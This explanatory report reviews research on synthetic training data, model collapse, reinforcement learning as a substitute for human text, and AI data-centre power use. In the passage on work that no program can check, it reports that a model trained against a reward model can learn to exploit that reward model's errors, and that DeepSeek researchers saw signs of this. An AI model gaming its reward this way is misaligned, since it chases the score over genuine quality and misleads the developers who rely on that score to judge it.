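One objection to training on model-written data is that a model can't write down facts it never learned. The formal version is the data processing inequality from information theory, which says that processing data can't add information about the world that the data didn't already contain. How much this matters in practice depends on how developers make the text.

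### Where new information could come from

The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a ready-made model paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then trained new models on the originals and paraphrases together. Although the facts still come from the page, rephrasing can help because a new wording gives the model another chance to learn what it missed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, cite a case in which Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

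To generate textbook-style data, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, gave a model keywords from web pages, rather than the pages themselves, and had it write chapters with definitions, examples and exercises. The facts in such a chapter come from the model's parameters, and so from the human text it was trained on, with the model's mistakes added.

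When a stronger model writes the training data, the student model also learns some of what the stronger model learned from a larger training set. This is called distillation, and it gives the student new information. It does not help a developer whose best model has already used all the available text, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

A developer can also keep only the outputs that pass a check, such as programs that run correctly or proofs that a computer verifies, though most writing has no such check. The check supplies the new information. If one attempt in eight passes, each attempt kept adds three bits (log2 of 8), equivalent to three yes-or-no answers. That is very little compared with a page of text, but it doesn't require anyone to have written the answer down before. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, gets new information in the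 same way.

### Model collapse

In the best-known case against synthetic data, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model trains on text written by the model before it. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the result. They continued for nine generations.

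The first model, trained on the original articles, had a perplexity of 34. When later generations were trained without any of those articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each new training set included a random 10% of them, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

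Models trained on text written by other models lose rare information first. If a model writes a million sentences, a fact that belongs in one sentence out of ten million will probably be missing, and the next model, trained on those sentences, can't learn it. Over many generations of models, the text becomes less varied.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how this works without any language:

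1. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those 100 numbers.
3. Draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with the calculated values, throw the old numbers away, and repeat.

Each calculation is slightly off by chance. The estimated variance (the square of the standard deviation) is right on average, but the errors multiply from round to round, and equal percentage errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original. With n numbers per round, the typical variance shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(n − 1) each time. The table gives the typical standard deviation that remains (own calculation).

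| Rounds | 10 numbers per round | 100 numbers per round | 1,000 numbers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.006 | 0.61 |

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the spread eventually shrinks to zero whenever the number of samples stays fixed, but the table shows that this takes a long time with large samples. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that it takes on the order of n rounds. It also finds that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred a million times will therefore last for any number of rounds that matters here, while one that occurred three times may disappear after a few. Real models also make errors because they are too small or imperfectly trained, and larger samples don't remove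 those errors.

### Keeping the original data

The process in the example fails because each round discards the old numbers. Developers training on text can keep their old copies of the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old data with keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "original" data was synthetic. In every round, the newest model generated another set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

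The error rose from round to round when new text replaced old, but stayed the same or fell when the text accumulated. Accumulating also means training on more text each round, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with purely synthetic data that grew just as fast. The error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original text matters, not only the amount of text.

They also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model:

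**Replacing: error = c × n**

**Accumulating: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)**

Here c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, and n is the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, replacing the data gives 100 times the original error, while accumulating it gives 1.63 times. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because the text from round n makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n².

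How a model's words are chosen also affects how fast quality declines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely words less often. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual wording from the start, so their experiment probably shows faster collapse than ordinary sampling would.

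Later research mostly supports the reply. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies found that the error stays bounded when developers add to the original data instead of discarding it. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models slowly got worse even with accumulated data, and their pictures lost details such as glasses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also cites a proof that training remains stable only if the share of real data stays high enough.

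Collapse therefore looks avoidable, but for the forecasts, synthetic text can replace missing human text only if it makes models better. In the formula for accumulated data, the first model is still the best, and the later ones are not much worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the similar point that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

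### Which mixtures help

To test training on synthetic text, Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on as many as 200 billion tokens. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters wrote the synthetic text. They measured how well each model predicted many kinds of human text.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
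|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, on larger amounts of data |
| Textbook-style only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. According to an earlier theory, even 1% of synthetic text could cause model collapse. They saw no sign of this with rephrased pages, though the textbook-style results fitted the theory better. They tested only one generation of models, so their results don't rule out gradual damage over several.

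The speed-up of 5 to 10 times was measured against training on unfiltered web pages, so it doesn't show that rephrasing would solve the data shortage. Rephrasing cleans up bad text, and developers already do much of that by filtering. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens also counts filtered text at its higher value, so multiplying it by five or ten would count the same benefit twice. The gain may also be smaller for the largest models, because Kang and colleagues found that bigger models did less well with a high share of synthetic text.

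*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher baseline, a well-filtered web collection called DCLM. The team, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens in different formats. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased text and half good web text, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The scores are low because the models are small.

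| Format of the rephrased half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| *DCLM only, nothing rephrased* | *13.8* |
| Shortened versions | 13.2 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.1 |
| Extracted facts in textbook style | 11.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from practice with the format of the tests. The table format raised the score on a reading test by nearly 19 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Tidy question-and-answer text helps a model more with exam questions than with predicting ordinary human writing. This may also explain why Niklaus and colleagues got the best scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend.

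Both teams found that training on a mixture worked better than training on synthetic text alone, and that using a larger model to write the synthetic text didn't help. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were usually enough. If most of the benefit came from distillation, a larger model should have produced better text, because it has more knowledge to pass on. The results suggest that rephrasing works mainly by presenting the facts in the source text in a form that is easier to learn from.

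Variety in model-written training data seems to matter more than neatness. When Niklaus and colleagues asked models for maths problems, every output they examined from Qwen 3 had a problem and a solution, but in a larger sample about three-quarters began with the same word. Only 68% of the outputs from another model, SmolLM2, contained complete solutions, yet models trained on its text performed better. A filter for complete solutions would have discarded about a third of SmolLM2's outputs. Nobody tested whether that would have helped, but checking the form of an output is clearly a poor substitute for checking whether its content is useful.

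### What developers disclose

Open models are already routinely trained on model-written text. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection includes two trillion rephrased tokens, and that several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pre-training. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes the rephrasing method of DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation. The method was part of the process that produced a 7-trillion-token training set for Arcee AI's AFM4.5B model.

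Two trillion tokens is less than 1% of the estimated stock of human text. So far, developers seem to use synthetic text mostly to improve their training sets rather than to make up for a shortage of human text. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's developers argue that the textbook-style text used to train Phi-4 particularly helps with reasoning, but concede that it has limited factual grounding and may lead the model to make more things up. Meta used synthetic reasoning data for Llama 4 in a separate stage after the main pre-training.

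These disclosures show that good models can be trained with large amounts of synthetic text, but not how much human text it replaced, because developers don't publish a second version of the model trained without the synthetic text.

### How far a fixed corpus stretches, and at what cost

Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured this directly in 2026, again with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 300 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B rephrased every page up to 32 times. They then calculated how much more human text an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss:

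- **Separate rephrasings:** 1.48 times as much
- **All rephrasings of a page joined into one long document, with the original last:** 1.64 times
- **The original page with written explanations inserted between its parts:** 1.80 times

With separate rephrasings, the gain had almost stopped growing at 32 per page. The two kinds of long document were still improving.

Even these modest gains may come partly from distillation, since Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. Kim and colleagues think the gains would remain without an outside model. They point out that a student with five times as many parameters gained more from the same synthetic text, whereas distillation should help a stronger student less. This is encouraging, but they haven't run the experiment with synthetic text written by a model trained only on the limited data, because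 such a model would be too weak to follow instructions.

If training sets double every year, a gain of 1.8 times postpones the exhaustion of human text by about ten months (arithmetic).

Synthetic text could also enlarge the corpus by making poor pages usable. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model only on good web pages and another on an equal mix of good pages and rephrased bad ones. The second scored 13.0, against 11.8 for the first. The indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, so if a developer starts with 100 trillion tokens of good text, recovering everything else would multiply that supply by about five. That is an upper limit, because duplicated pages and spam contain little to recover.

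Generating the text takes little compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a quadrillion tokens would take 30 million H100-hours, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed about thirty times as many hours per token.

Rephrasing can also be a better use of compute than more training. *RePro* (2025) compares two models given the same total compute. One trained four times on the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, while part of the other's compute went to rephrasing the pool. The second model did better in all five test categories.

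Most of the added compute goes to training on the extra text. In the experiment with 200 million tokens, 32 rephrasings per page come to about 3.7 billion tokens, so one pass over them takes almost nineteen times as much training compute as one pass over the originals. The rephrasings helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with enough human text could get the same improvement with only 2.2 times the compute (1.48 squared). Rephrasing on this scale makes sense only once human text has run out and compute is plentiful.

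None of these gains alone closes the hundredfold gap between 100 trillion tokens and the text that Cotra's medium-horizon anchor needs. Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing still helps an ensemble, so the gains may partly multiply. Multiplying the largest gain of each kind (13 times from ensembles, 1.8 times from rephrasing and 5 times from recovering poor pages) gives 117 times. Nobody has combined all three, and the first two figures come from experiments on 200 million tokens or fewer, so 117 is much closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

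## Experiments on reinforcement learning as a substitute for human text

Repetition, rephrasing and filtering all start from human-written text, but reinforcement learning needs far less of it. A developer supplies tasks and a way to score the results, and the model produces the rest of its training data by attempting the tasks. Cotra already assumes in her medium- and long-horizon anchors that most of a model's experience comes from doing tasks, so her later-century probability depends heavily on whether this kind of training works.

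### How the training works

The easiest tasks to score have answers that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a coding problem with test cases. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on such tasks. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at the question. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
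2. A program scores each attempt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct:

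- Average score: 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25
- Standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43
- Each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = +1.7
- Each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = −0.6

Each correct attempt has three times as much influence as each wrong one. If only one of the 16 were correct, its result would be +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 succeed. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right layout, which this example leaves out.)

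The model is trained without being shown how to reach an answer. Two safeguards keep the training stable. One limits how much a single adjustment can change the probability of an attempt, and the other penalises large departures from an earlier copy of the model.

### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to V3-Base, a model it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which works out to about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%.

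R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches partway through. But it mixed Chinese with English and did poorly at writing. To make R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 more examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

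The questions contain very little text. Guo and colleagues list about 80,000 reasoning questions and give average lengths for three kinds, ranging from 122 to 420 tokens. Even at 500 tokens each, the questions would total 40 million tokens, about 1/370,000 of V3-Base's pre-training text.

Much of the model's ability came from that pre-training text, though. The text included a lot of maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned some reasoning from those answers. The experiment shows that training on checkable questions can greatly improve a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens, but not that it can replace those tokens.

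### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance depends on compute. They fitted this curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)**

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training. R₀ is the share before training, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches. M is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, ten times M produces 91% of the total gain and a hundred times M produces 99%.

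Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on maths problems held out of the training set. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers, a small technical change, had raised the ceiling from 52%. Many other choices, such as the order of the questions, mostly affected how fast a model approached the ceiling.

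A success rate has to level off, since it can't exceed 100%. The 61% ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of questions, because more compute in this experiment meant more passes over the same 53,000 maths problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, the larger model in the study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curves therefore can't show where the method stops improving if models and question sets grow along with compute.

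Developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pre-training compute for OpenAI's main models usually rose about a hundredfold per generation, which would have given GPT-5 about 1e27 FLOP. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

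Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to reinforcement learning. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers all later training. From around September 2024, new methods let developers improve models by using more compute for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

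OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the experiments needed, and perhaps also the post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. A delay would have hurt OpenAI's position against its competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

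Under the Chinchilla rule, a model pre-trained with a tenth of the compute needs about a third as much text (1/√10). If training sets otherwise double every year, this saving would postpone the exhaustion of human text by about 20 months, twice the delay from the best rephrasing method. The saving applies only to the kinds of work that the new training improves, such as coding and search.

Developers can't repeat the saving indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months. Further growth would then be about as expensive as growth in pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore did not expect this pace to last much more than a year, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

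### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it has learned from text, then a shortage of text still limits what models can do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem, with a chance p of success on each attempt:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

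A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve a problem at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original (base) models solved more problems when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, the largest base model's score was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In one training run, the share of training questions solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256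 attempts fell.

For example, suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and training raises that chance to 90% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read through the reasoning on the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The result was the same for code, where a guess hardly ever passes all the tests for a program. By contrast, distillation raised pass@k at every k, but it requires a stronger model to learn from.

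Longer training may improve accuracy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that continuing a run for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. It also examines 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 181 high-school competition problems, each of which at least one of 21 open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did poorly on it, including Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which had gone through prolonged training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini could solve, so the test isn't beyond language models in general.

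Other results show gains that the overall score can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Training only on the questions with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier questions could lower it.

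Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the most convincing explanation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because they controlled everything their models learned from. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

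On problems as easy as those in pre-training, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the training problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training (11 to 14 operations). When the training problems were much harder, the models succeeded too rarely to learn from them. This could explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities, since they tested maths and code, which pre-training already covers well.

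The models also needed some text to start from. For word problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning helped only if at least 1% of the pre-training examples came from that setting; 0.1% was too little. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, 1% would be 400 billion tokens, more than many specialised fields have. But nobody knows whether the threshold stays at 1% for larger models.

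When a task has many steps, becoming more reliable at each one can give a model a new ability. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build complex solutions it could not produce before. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its training text, but only in small steps from what the text taught it. The experiments used small models, and much larger runs may take models further.

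### How little information an attempt gives

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much to learn from as an hour of pre-training. A model gets something to learn from at every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score.

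A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If 1% of attempts succeed, the average is 0.08 bits per score. The correctness scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes (own calculation).

Yet those 670 kilobytes raised the model's competition score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Bits differ in value because much of the information in ordinary text is about incidental wording, while a score on a maths problem is about the exact skill the developer wants. A constant loss of efficiency would make reinforcement learning more expensive without making its returns fall faster. But the loss grows if attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did. Developers can reduce it by scoring the separate steps of an attempt, which improved accuracy in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

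Bio Anchors already accounts for this compute, because its estimate is proportional to the horizon length, which is how long one must wait to judge an attempt. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to give more weight to the medium- and long-horizon anchors, but not to add more compute to their estimates.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also uses OpenAI's benchmark results to show that letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer a question helps about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early increases in reinforcement learning were practical because developers started with so little. If reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total, but multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. Ord concludes that future gains will come mostly from longer answers, and that people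 should expect powerful AI later than they otherwise would.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's 10,000-to-100 ratio comes from one company's models during the method's first years, so the lack of data is a good reason not to extend the ratio over decades.

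### Where the tasks come from

A model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so a developer needs harder tasks as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend tasks that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within several, and periodically retesting the model on the whole pool. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also proposes gradually increasing the difficulty, so that the model can learn to solve problems it could never solve at first.

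Even in maths, reliable tasks take work to find. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 53,682 problems and dropped 36% in the first round of filtering, partly to avoid answers that a program might misjudge. They describe seven ways automatic checkers go wrong, such as reading only one answer when a problem has two valid ones.

Computers can generate some kinds of task. DeepSeek's training set included generated logic and arithmetic puzzles. The company also had an earlier model write test cases for more than 7,000 programming problems, and kept only the tests that accepted known correct solutions and caught known errors. Generated tasks can take a system further in board games, where AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The rules of a game provide an endless supply of new positions and a reliable way to tell who won, but most work has no equivalent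 of either.

Reinforcement learning on practical work needs an environment, such as a computer with real software on it. Epoch AI names the speed of building environments as one limit on how fast post-training can grow. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that broader ability will probably need far bigger and better environments, and mentions a proposal by the company Mechanize to train on thousands of diverse tasks. Running the environments also takes time and compute. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) leaves out coding because running the programs takes too many resources.

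Cotra's figures allow a rough estimate of how many tasks a transformative model might need. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP equals about 90 trillion attempts of nine hours each. If her full thousandfold gain from algorithms went entirely into reducing the experience needed, the total would fall to 90 billion attempts. Dividing that by R1-Zero's rate of about 26 attempts per question gives about 3.5 billion different tasks.

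People couldn't write that many, so computers would have to generate nearly all of them. The true number may be much lower, because the calculation assumes that every piece of training data is a full nine-hour task. R1-Zero, by contrast, learned most of what it knew from text and then needed only a few million short attempts.

### Work that no program can check

For reinforcement learning to replace text in general, practice on checkable tasks would have to improve other work too. DeepSeek published scores from before and after it trained R1 on reasoning tasks. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a model to judge which of two answers people would prefer.

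| Test | Before reasoning training | After it | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval (preferred answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The reasoning training improved scores in maths and exams but helped little on the two tests of preferred answers, and the score on one of them fell. The gains in the first three rows are partly a recovery, because R1-Zero had scored 77.9% in maths and 30.3% on SimpleQA before DeepSeek's fine-tuning on readable examples lowered both. R1 is an early example from January 2025, and later methods may transfer better.

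Most of the later improvement in preferred answers came from the final stage, which used a different kind of score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers are better, using 66,000 pairs of answers that its V3 model had compared. A reward model can score any kind of work, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of doing better work. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this and used these scores in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. They call the problem an open challenge for complex tasks such as writing, which no program can score reliably. They left mathematical proofs out of the training set because checking them was too difficult.

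This matters because Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. Some of that work, such as coding, has built-in checks, but choosing a research question or judging an argument does not, and an experiment may take months to produce a result.

### More compute for less text

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training and about 1/370,000 as much text, which works out to roughly 14,000 times as much compute per human-written token. This is a good tradeoff for a developer with plenty of chips and no new text.

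Epoch AI estimates that human text can support a balanced pre-training run of about 5e28 FLOP. A developer able to carry out the 2e29 FLOP run projected for 2030 could use a quarter of the compute for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. A lack of text would not stop such a run, as long as there were enough useful tasks.

Long tasks could slow reinforcement learning down. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, which would take 14 months if each step had to wait an hour for its attempts to finish. Khatri and colleagues got good results when they let the training run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. An eightfold overlap would cut the 14 months to under two. With nine-hour tasks and the same overlap, however, the run would still take 16 months, and more chips wouldn't shorten it unless they made each attempt faster.

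Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pre-training is. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, some chips generate attempts while others adjust the parameters, and the generating chips can keep working for a while with slightly outdated parameters. Distant data centres could therefore probably share the work without the constant exchange of adjustments that pre-training needs. This would let a developer use electricity wherever it is available. However, a 2e29 FLOP run would still need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 6 GW of power.

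## The record on electricity and grid connections

In its 2024 projections, Epoch AI ranked electricity first among the physical limits on training runs. Since then, developers have built the first AI data centres of about a gigawatt and have faced long waits for equipment and, in some states, political opposition.

### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. That was 1.5% of world consumption, and data centres' use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*.

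Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024 and equal to an average of 55 GW. Data centres that specialise in AI used 50% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives these figures and projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand.

That projection assumes slower growth than in 2025: 14% a year, from 485 to 950 TWh in five years. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity use over the same period, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Its projection for 2030 hardly changed after a year of booming investment. In April 2025 it was 945 TWh, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. The IEA attributes this to shortages of equipment and grid connections, which make faster growth before 2030 less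 likely. It thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

Efficiency gains make total electricity use harder to predict. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But newer uses, such as agents that carry out many steps on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

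### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates each site's IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware. The table shows the three largest sites in November 2026 and the five largest by planned capacity.

| Site | November 2026 (MW) | Planned (MW) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
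| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment add 20% to 40%, so New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW in all. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's 10% lead over Colossus 2, which ranked first in September, could easily be wrong.

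The record for a single site's power capacity rose from 300 MW, set by the first Colossus in March 2025, to 1.2 GW in 20 months, so it doubled about every ten months. That is slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues found in data up to 2025. The IEA's satellite tracking shows similar growth in the total capacity of AI data centres, which more than tripled in 18 months. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

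The sites under construction suggest slower growth. Fairwater Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months from New Carlisle's present size. However, Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, so a project that starts later could set a higher record.

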